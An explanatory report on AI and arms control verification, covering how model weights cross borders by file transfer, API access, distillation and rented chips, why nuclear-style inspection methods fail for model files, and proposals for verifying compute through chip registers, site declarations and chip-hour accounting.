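# AI capability that travels as model files and API access: what it means for diplomacy and treaty verification

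## How AI capability crosses borders as data

Arms control, in which states agree to limit their weapons, has dealt with physical objects for most of its history. Inspectors count missile launchers, seal containers of uranium and watch what leaves a factory, and a government that wants to cheat has to build or move something large. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this practice badly because the most capable AI systems are models that exist as data. A company can pass their abilities to another country by sending a file, or by answering a foreign customer's questions over the internet without sending the file. Governments might want agreements to limit what anyone builds or to share it, and in either case each party needs some way to tell whether the others are keeping their word.

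### What a model file contains

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short description of how to use them. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, defines weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to an input. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights based on examples. Running the finished model on a new input, called inference, means doing a great deal of arithmetic with that input and the weights.

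Both stages use compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or by how many chips are used and for how long. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, which has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. But the trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing.

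The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released its model Kimi K3 as downloadable files in July 2026. A copy on Hugging Face, a website for downloading models, consists of 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes. Nearly all of that is in 96 numbered weight files, most of them about 17 gigabytes each. The other files include a 7-kilobyte configuration file and a few short programs that prepare text and images for the model.

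The weight files have a simple layout, which Docs.rs, a software documentation library, describes byte by byte. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format holds no executable code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. An inspector could learn the model's dimensions from the header, but would learn very little from the numbers about what the model can do because, in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's judgement, current techniques for studying the inside of a model are not good enough to verify it to another party.

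A model needs more than its weights to run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what else is required: the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them. "Open-source" also implies freedom to use and change the model for any purpose. The software developer Willison (2026) observed that Moonshot keeps to the term "open weight" for Kimi K3, whose licence requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using it commercially.

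### How long a transfer takes

How long it takes to send a model depends on how many parameters it has, how many bytes each one takes up, and how fast the connection is.

transfer time in seconds = (parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) ÷ line speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A fully used line of 10 gigabits per second can send it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer takes twice as long. Developers often store weights with less precision. Moonshot used four bits, or half a byte, for most of the weights in Kimi K3, so that model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes about 21 minutes to send on the same line.

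A sender can first encrypt the file, converting it into a coded form that only someone with the right key can read. The encrypted copy is practically the same size as the original, and without the key all of it, including the header, looks like random data. The sender can also spread the transfer over time. Sending a terabyte over 30 days takes only about 3 megabits a second, roughly the traffic of one household watching a film.

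Anyone who downloads or steals a model file still needs enough chips to run it. Holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes at least 17 Nvidia H100 NVL processors, each with about 96 gigabytes, and running the model takes more memory. Treaty proposals differ on how much this requirement limits recipients.

### Four routes across a border

The most obvious way to move AI capability across a border is to send the model file. Capability also crosses when foreigners use a model as a service, train a new model on its answers, or rent chips in another country.

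| Route | What crosses the border | What stays behind | Who can see it | Can the sender take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | The model file | The original, unchanged | Sender and recipient, or everyone if the developer publishes it | No |
| API access | Questions one way, answers the other | The weights | The provider sees both | The provider can end access but cannot recall answers |
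| Training on a model's answers | Answers in bulk | The stronger model's weights | The provider sees the questions but not their purpose | No |
| Rented chips abroad | Code and data one way, results or a new model the other | The chips | The chips' owner sees the customer, the hours and the power use | The owner can end the rental but cannot recall a model that has left |

Sending a copy of a model's weights leaves the sender's own copy intact, so the transfer would not show up under material accountancy, the nuclear inspection method in which inspectors compare declared stocks and flows of material with their own measurements and treat a shortfall as a warning. Copies also multiply quickly once a developer publishes the weights. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.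 Moonshot, the developer, can sue a company that breaks the licence, but it cannot delete the file from somebody else's data centre. The owner of a closed model has the same problem if its weights are stolen.

An application programming interface, or API, is a channel through which one program requests a service from another. A user with API access to an AI model sends queries over a network and gets answers, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can refuse a query, keep a log or close an account. Someone who holds the weights can do more, including computing the full set of probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, retraining the model, and continuing to use it whatever the developer later decides. Still, a foreign ministry with a subscription gets most of the model's practical benefit while the subscription lasts, without possessing anything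 that a customs officer would recognise.

The US Department of Commerce's now-defunct *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the weights of the most advanced models under export control. But its terms for authorised data-centre operators specified that API access was not prohibited, and it exempted weights that developers published.

**Training on a model's answers.** Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaker model as a student that learns by imitating a teacher. A customer collects many answers through ordinary API accounts and uses them as training examples. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in architecture and size, so comparing the two models' files may not reveal where the student's skill came from.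 Each query can look like normal use on its own, so the provider has to judge from the volume and pattern of queries whether a customer is building a competitor. How much of the teacher's ability the student acquires is disputed.

Remote access means using chips or software over a network without possessing them. A developer whose own country cannot buy the best chips can rent them in a third country, upload its code and data, train a model and download the weights. The chips stay in the data centre, and the record of their sale shows a lawful delivery to its owner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies such rental as a workaround that defeats any check based on locating hardware or tracing its shipment. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce warned cloud providers that helping certain foreign customers train advanced models carried a "substantial risk" of an unlicensed export of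 the weights, "due to their digital nature".

A developer can combine several of these routes. It might train a student model on an American model's answers, using rented chips in a third country, and then publish the weights. A treaty that closed only one route would leave the developer free to use the others.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Encryption protects data much better in storage and in transit than while it is being processed. A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted on disk, so that someone who steals the disk without the key cannot use them. The TLS standard encrypts traffic between a user and a server, so that the companies whose cables carry it cannot read it. The AI provider can still read the query, because its machines normally decrypt it to answer.

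While a model is in use, the processor ordinarily needs its numbers unencrypted to do arithmetic with them, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing, a hardware feature of recent chips, isolates the computation even from the machine's operator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a use for it in verification. A developer would supply a secret model and an evaluator would supply secret tests. Both would review the code that brings the two together, and each would learn only the result. But the board thinks this confidentiality is unlikely to hold against every attacker with the resources of a state.

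An outsider who cannot decrypt API traffic can still observe its volume, its timing and the network addresses it passes between. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From the traffic patterns alone, their software nearly always identified the model, and it identified the kind of request about three times in four.

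These were favourable laboratory conditions. The models were small, the software had been trained on labelled traffic from every candidate, and the observer sat beside the user. Pouryousef and colleagues note that in older research on website traffic, laboratory success did not always carry over to real networks.

Even if it did carry over, it would help little with a copied file. Traffic patterns reveal information about a conversation because the rhythm of the answers depends on the model and the question, but a bulk transfer has no such rhythm. An encrypted terabyte of weights looks like an encrypted terabyte of hospital scans. The sender can also split the file up, slow the transfer down or send it through a relay in another country, which hides the true endpoint.

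The owner of a data centre is much better placed than an outside observer, because the owner can cap how much data leaves. The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted the operators it authorised abroad to monitor and limit the output of every connection that gave access to model weights. It set stricter terms for any connection fast enough to carry the weights out within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is only about half a megabit a second.

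### Who holds the strongest models

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available model is American and closed, while the strongest open-weight model, which anyone may download, is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, led with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, already ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot announced it in October. The research group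 Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. These figures cover only public models. Developers may hold stronger ones privately, and Raschka allows that they may have reached the same scores earlier than the release dates suggest.

### Verification, and four answers to the problem

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party keeps an agreement, and monitoring means gathering that evidence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral from cooperative verification. A state can act unilaterally, using satellites and spies, or the two sides can cooperate, with one trying to demonstrate that it complies and the other examining what it offers. Satellites can show where a rival is building data centres and power lines, but Harack and colleagues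 find them of limited use for learning what the computers inside are doing. Most of the claims that an AI treaty might need to test are about that computing activity, such as how large a training run was, whether the developer carried out the promised safety tests, and what a deployed model is doing now.

There are four competing views on this problem. Sceptics hold that treaty inspection cannot follow AI, because a party can copy, hide and send model files without leaving anything to count. Advocates of compute limits would have treaties count chips and data centres instead of files, because hardware is physical and much harder to conceal. A third group, mostly technical researchers, proposes checking models and computations directly, with cryptography and special hardware that would let a state prove what it ran without revealing its secrets. Supporters of export control would have each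 government decide, under its own law, which models foreigners may have and how they may use its chips remotely.

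## The case that treaty inspection cannot follow AI

The bluntest version of the sceptics' case is Dodge and Hochberg (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They accuse the United States and China of the same "category error", treating AI as a kind of weapon that suits arms control. In arms control, negotiators agree on a numerical limit and inspectors check that nobody exceeds it. Dodge and Hochberg see AI as a general-purpose capability, and they say states are really competing over the industry behind it, meaning chips, chip factories, skilled people and energy.

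Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) at noon, and helps design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". An inspector who counted the owner's models before and after would get the same number and learn nothing about the phishing. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.

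They also argue on political grounds that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side ignored it. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who thought meaningful arms control between serious adversaries was politically impossible, and they call the Soviet and Russian record of compliance extremely poor. But Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports a widely held view that Washington and Moscow mostly complied with the treaties limiting their nuclear arsenals.

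Fear of cheating applies to any treaty between rivals, but the technical claim that inspectors would have nothing to inspect is specific to AI. People who are not hostile to arms control also hold a version of it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others, and concluded that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". The way to test the claim is to try each method inspectors already use on a model file.

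### Weighing and counting

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows countries without nuclear weapons to run reactors if they accept inspection. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency's inspectors check the declaration by material accountancy. They treat a plant, or part of one, as an area with its own books. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation for closing those books at the end of an accounting period:

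MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the stock at the beginning (PB) plus everything that came in (X), minus everything that went out (Y) and the stock the operator finds at the end (PE). Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 1,000 and ships 990. Its books show 50 kilograms. If the operator finds only 47, MUF is 3 kilograms.

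A gap of that size need not mean theft, because nobody can measure plutonium in pipes and tanks exactly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent at plants of this type, or roughly 10 kilograms here. It defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, as 8 kilograms. So a bomb's worth could go missing from a large plant without exceeding the measurement error. Inspectors add cameras and seals to reduce this risk, but the agency admits that it can offer credible but not absolute assurance.

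The same equation would not detect that a model had been copied. A company that starts the year with one copy of its weights, records no transfers, and ends the year with one copy has a MUF of zero, even if an employee sent a copy to a foreign server in March. Inspectors would have to look for the extra copy, which could be on any disk in any country.

The 8-kilogram figure, which inspectors use to judge how large a loss matters, has no counterpart for AI either. Inspectors also base how soon they must detect a loss on estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. One copy of an AI model carries the whole capability, and a recipient with chips ready could use it the same day.

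### Watching the gate

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Compliance was awkward to check at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, which had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway cars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

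The negotiators designed the inspections around those 20 centimetres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history, up to 30 American inspectors could live at Votkinsk, watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any railway car big enough to hold a banned missile, and an X-ray system called CargoScan let them look inside missile canisters. Eight times a year they could have a canister of their choice opened. Soviet inspectors had a matching post outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*.

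Missile inspection worked because a missile is too big to leave a site except through a gate, and because inspectors could tell a legal missile from an illegal one by measuring its second stage. A model can leave a data centre over the network, where encryption hides what is passing through. Kimi K3 also fits on a drive that an employee can carry out in a pocket. Even if inspectors could open the file, its size and layout would not show whether the model was legal, because a developer can retrain a model for a forbidden purpose without changing either.

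A treaty could cap the amount of data that leaves a building, as the US Commerce Department once planned to do for some data centres abroad. That might work where a company only trains or stores models, but it would work badly where the company also serves customers. A service that sends out a billion two-kilobyte answers a day would need a cap of at least two terabytes a day, which is more than enough to let out a full copy of Kimi K3.

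### Satellites, seals and swabs

Some arms control needs no inspectors on the ground. In November 2026, *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) proposed that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, and satellites can count missiles and bombers, so the pledge would require only a political commitment and an agreed list of the systems it covers. Arms controllers call a state's satellites and other sensors national technical means.

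Several Cold War treaties gave this kind of watching legal protection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed 33 treaties in a database at Uppsala University and found ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's national technical means and seven that forbid concealment. All are in bilateral treaties. The ban on concealment seems hard to apply to AI. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not a file, and encrypting a file, which is how one would conceal it, is something banks and hospitals do with their own data every day.

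Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they also use seals. The IAEA uses two kinds. An active seal has a battery and a loop, often of fibre-optic cable, and logs every opening. A passive seal has no electronics, but its number and unique markings let an inspector who returns months later check that it is the same seal and that nobody has broken it. An inspector could seal a cabinet containing a disk and later confirm that nobody had opened it, but the seal would not detect copies of the disk's files made before the inspector arrived or taken through a network cable afterwards.

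Inspectors would also struggle to track model files by numbering each copy, as they do with containers. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint that identifies a file exactly, but whoever makes a secret copy will not register it, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

Nuclear inspectors wipe equipment and walls with very clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in those particles can reveal what materials a plant has handled, including in the past, and whether that matches what the state declared. Computing leaves no comparable residue. A training run gives off heat, which disperses, and leaves electricity bills and log files. The operator keeps the logs and can edit or erase them. A forensic examiner might recover parts of a deleted model from a disk, but would first need to be given the right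 disk.

### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory at short notice, including sites that have not been declared. The other member may not refuse. In principle, this method best suits a hidden model, because inspectors do not have to wait for a declaration.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that, in practice, members have not made the demand when a great power backs the suspected violator. They suggest that an AI treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitors notice unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would address governments' reluctance, but a model could still leave a building over a fast line while the inspectors were on their way to the airport. If they did find a suspicious disk, they would need the decryption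 key to read it.

Inspectors would also have to judge whether an AI capability they found was dangerous, which chemical inspectors seldom have to do. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so a positive sample more or less settles the question. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

### Why some technologies get inspections and others do not

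Missiles, nuclear fuel and nerve agents have been hard to inspect in different ways, and Vaynman and Volpe try to explain the differences with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two look alike, inspectors have to get closer. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors who get close will also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 weapon technologies into the four combinations of these variables.

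| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the economy or the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the superpowers agreed limits and at first checked them by satellite | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited tonnage and relied on each side's own intelligence |
| **Military uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: states accepted close inspection, because it revealed little about their other forces | Cyberweapons, drones and, since about 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

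Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Technologies can move in and out of it. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked to inspect Soviet launch sites, because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and facilities as the military. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could tell the two apart in overhead imagery, and Washington stopped asking for inspections.

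Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify by purpose. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could generally work out what a Soviet satellite was for. Then engineers developed spacecraft that could dock with one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that the inspections required might reveal too much about American military satellites.

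Biological weapons are the only technology in the dead zone with a treaty, but that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no standing system of verification. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. An inspector would have to examine the tank up close to know which, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley adds that ordinary politics also caused an attempt to write a verification protocol to fail in 2001, after governments quarrelled over commercial confidentiality, biodefence research and export controls.

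Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category. They think a military model will look like a civilian one, with any sign of its purpose deep in the software, and that AI will spread through so many weapons and products that no state will want to open it to inspectors. They advise governments to limit what states do with AI rather than the technology itself. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

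This is the best scholarly support that the sceptics have, but the prediction about AI goes beyond the evidence for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and their delivery vehicles. They excluded components such as microprocessors, technologies that merely improve a weapon, and means of production, which rules out both general-purpose models and data centres full of chips. They do say that most of the excluded technologies would also have fallen in the dead zone, and that no international agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the absence of agreements is weaker evidence for the theory than it would otherwise be. The theory explains well why a search for dangerous models would meet resistance, but the study did not test whether states could count chips.

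### Treaties without inspectors

Governments have often signed treaties that nobody can verify, although sceptics tend to assume that they should not. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used the Uppsala database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide. Some give an independent body the right to check, some ask parties to report on themselves, and some only let parties raise concerns. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight of any kind, which is a large share for agreements that sceptics treat as close to pointless. The count gives a minor pact the same weight as a treaty on the superpowers' arsenals, and it does not show how well the parties behaved.

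In the same count, 17 new agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s, which is bad news for anyone who hopes for a strong AI treaty. *Trust but Quantify*, a study by Wan, Miars and colleagues from the same project, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thorough their verification was. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, got about 59 and the INF Treaty about 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention got 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores mean little. But biological weapons are hardly less dangerous than medium-range missiles, and the study attributes such outliers mainly to the politics of the time. The highest-scoring treaties came largely from two superpowers that had the same reasons to insist on inspection.

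Good inspection methods can do little once the politics changes, as happened with New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, according to *After New START* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the two sides exchanged data twice a year and had a right to 18 on-site inspections annually. Russia suspended its part in the inspections in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, no treaty now caps strategic nuclear weapons,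 for the first time since 1972.

The United States wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it wanted something done about China's growing arsenal, but China declined to negotiate. The existing treaty lapsed even though its verification provisions were among the most thorough ever written. This supports the sceptics' political argument but not their technical one, because missiles had not become harder to count.

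The nuclear test ban negotiations of 1963 suggest what governments do when they cannot reliably detect part of what they want to ban. Early that year the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not products of the science. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that both sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

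### The plant that makes the file

One reply to the sceptics is that nuclear inspectors have never tried to follow information either, though bomb designs can be copied by anyone who has them. Baker explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step, while designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple. For a leading AI model, the hard step is training, which takes thousands of advanced chips. Daley calls a training cluster "a physical industrial installation" and thinks it is reasonable to monitor, at least for now.

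The methods that failed on model files work better on chips. Chips can't be copied like files, so the accountancy equation works again. It works better than it does for plutonium, because chips are counted in whole numbers and measurement error can't hide missing ones. A seal on a rack of processors shows whether someone has opened it, and satellites can find the building. The number of sites need not be a problem either, since the IAEA already carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

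Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking chips would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes inventing ways to check a chip's work without exposing its owner's secrets, a problem that also worries Daley. Baker's history gives some grounds for patience, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems, which have had no known major failure, came after weaker ones. Until the 1990s, inspectors looked mainly at sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. An early inspection system for AI would probably miss things too.

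Dodge and Hochberg reject this reply. They list computing time among the things no inspector can check or cap, and they point to smuggled servers and to Chinese organisations that rent restricted chips over the internet. Yet they also want Washington to control hardware, cloud access and "the chips already in the wild", which it could not do without being able to find the chips. Their evidence shows that current enforcement has gaps and gives good reason to doubt a treaty that depends on Chinese candour, but it does not show that chips cannot be counted.

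The sceptics are right about what happens after training. The comparison with a bomb design fails at that point, because every new bomb needs its own plutonium, whereas a trained model needs only enough chips to run. The 17 processors that can hold Kimi K3's weights would go unnoticed in any office building. Inspectors might notice the far larger number needed to serve millions of people, but a state that wanted one working copy for its intelligence service would be very hard to catch. Daley adds that monitors provide "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it.

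A treaty could plausibly limit how states make the most capable models. But current arms control methods could not verify a state's promise to keep a finished model within its borders, hold only a set number of copies, or use it only for peaceful work. A promise to destroy a model would be the hardest to verify. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors verified the elimination of the missiles themselves. Inspectors could watch a government delete a copy of a model, but they would not know how many copies remained.

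## The case for counting chips and data centres instead of files

Advocates of compute limits want inspectors to monitor the chips that train a model instead of tracking the model file. The number of chips a developer needs depends on the size of the training run, how long it lasts, how fast the chips are, and how busy the developer keeps them (their utilisation).

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

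A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips 90 days, assuming each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The chips run below full speed because they spend much of the time waiting for data from one another. At this rate, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses 45 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town.

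Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A one-terabyte model fits in a single server of eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all, which leaves a little room for users' conversations. The training run took about 4,000 servers of that size. Repeating it on 1,000 hidden chips would take nearly eight years, but someone who stole the finished model could start using it on eight chips the same day.

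*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking anything smaller would bring inspectors into minor computer rooms and even people's homes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

### A register that starts at the factory

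The first step is a register of chips, which is easiest to start at the factory because so few factories make advanced chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Each new chip would get an entry with its serial number, owner and location, and the owner would update the entry whenever the chip was moved or sold, until it was scrapped. Inspectors at the factory would compare the number of chips leaving with the number of new entries.

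*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden building may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several buildings, but all the chips pass through the same narrow supply chain.

Inspectors would not have to see every chip. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them to an undeclared site. The inspectors pick 100 entries at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

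1 − (1 − 0.032)^100 ≈ 96 per cent

If the country has moved only 1,000 chips, the same sample has about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips to restore a 95 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that the owner cannot show inspectors the same chip twice or put a missing chip's number on a cheaper one. Baker and colleagues suggest using identifiers that are hard to fake, with video cameras as a further check.

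Someone also has to confirm that each chip is where the register lists it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, compares three ways of doing this. Visits by inspectors work well but cost a lot. A video tour is cheaper, but the owner could stage it or fake it with AI. The third method is to measure how long the chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

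The timing test relies on a secret key inside the chip to prove that the right chip is replying. Scher and Thiergart consider this key the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can send the replies from somewhere else. They doubt that current chips protect the key well enough against a government.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

Companies and governments with large clusters of chips would declare where the chips are and what they use them for. Location is less sensitive than use. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although that information would have helped an attacker. A full declaration of use would include weights and training code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would need a way to check the declaration without reading either.

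Once a site is on the list, inspectors can count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues would also borrow a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Data centre inspectors would look for space for a second, undeclared cluster.

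A government could search for undeclared sites by looking for large buildings that give off a lot of heat, tracking orders for cooling equipment and transformers, and reading local news and social media. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements, because a state could build underground, disguise a data centre as another kind of facility, or divide the chips among many small sites. But hiding a data centre carries its own risks. A state that wanted an underwater one might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's employees might reveal the project.

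The regime therefore relies mainly on the chip register. If inspectors have accounted for nearly all the chips, few would be left to equip a secret data centre.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether someone is using them for a forbidden training run. Existing law offers little help. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that regulators there, as elsewhere, have no independent way to check the figures that developers report.

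Compute accounting is one way to check how a site uses its chips. In one example, a training run takes 69 million chip-hours, and a site with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. The operator logs every job, and inspectors test whether the log is true and whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

Suppose inspectors can account for the chips' time to within 10 per cent. A developer could then hide about 11 million chip-hours at one site, far too few for the training run. But seven such sites could hide enough, if the developer managed to split the training among them. The permitted error therefore has to be small for the whole country. Baker and colleagues concede that measurements from outside the chip work best when some undeclared use is tolerable.

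Electricity is the simplest thing to measure, and data centres already have meters. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for use, but only for coarse detection. A climate simulation can also draw a lot of power for weeks, so it could be mistaken for AI training, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that looks at power, network traffic and chip activity together has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators in those tests were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software on an operator who disguised the job.

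A counter inside the chip would be more precise. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's low-level software may be able to interfere with them. Ansari describes one proposal for a design that is harder to tamper with, though nobody has built a working version. It would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

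Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that does not require reading the owner's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the huge updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. The owner could keep selling AI services while inspectors monitored the cables.

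### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four checks: that a data centre's owner did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no large clusters exist elsewhere. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check the inspectors do worst, so the regime is about as good as its weakest check.

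Each part could be done by several methods, which Baker and colleagues group into six "layers". They believe each layer, if fully developed, could do all four parts on its own, and that states should combine several in case one fails.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it has done | Researchers have often broken such features, and owners usually cannot repair them after manufacture |
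| Taps on the cables between chips | Devices that both sides have examined sample the traffic and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work and check that it explains the power used | Small violations can hide in the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to inspectors in confidence | A violator can restrict the secret to a few loyal people |
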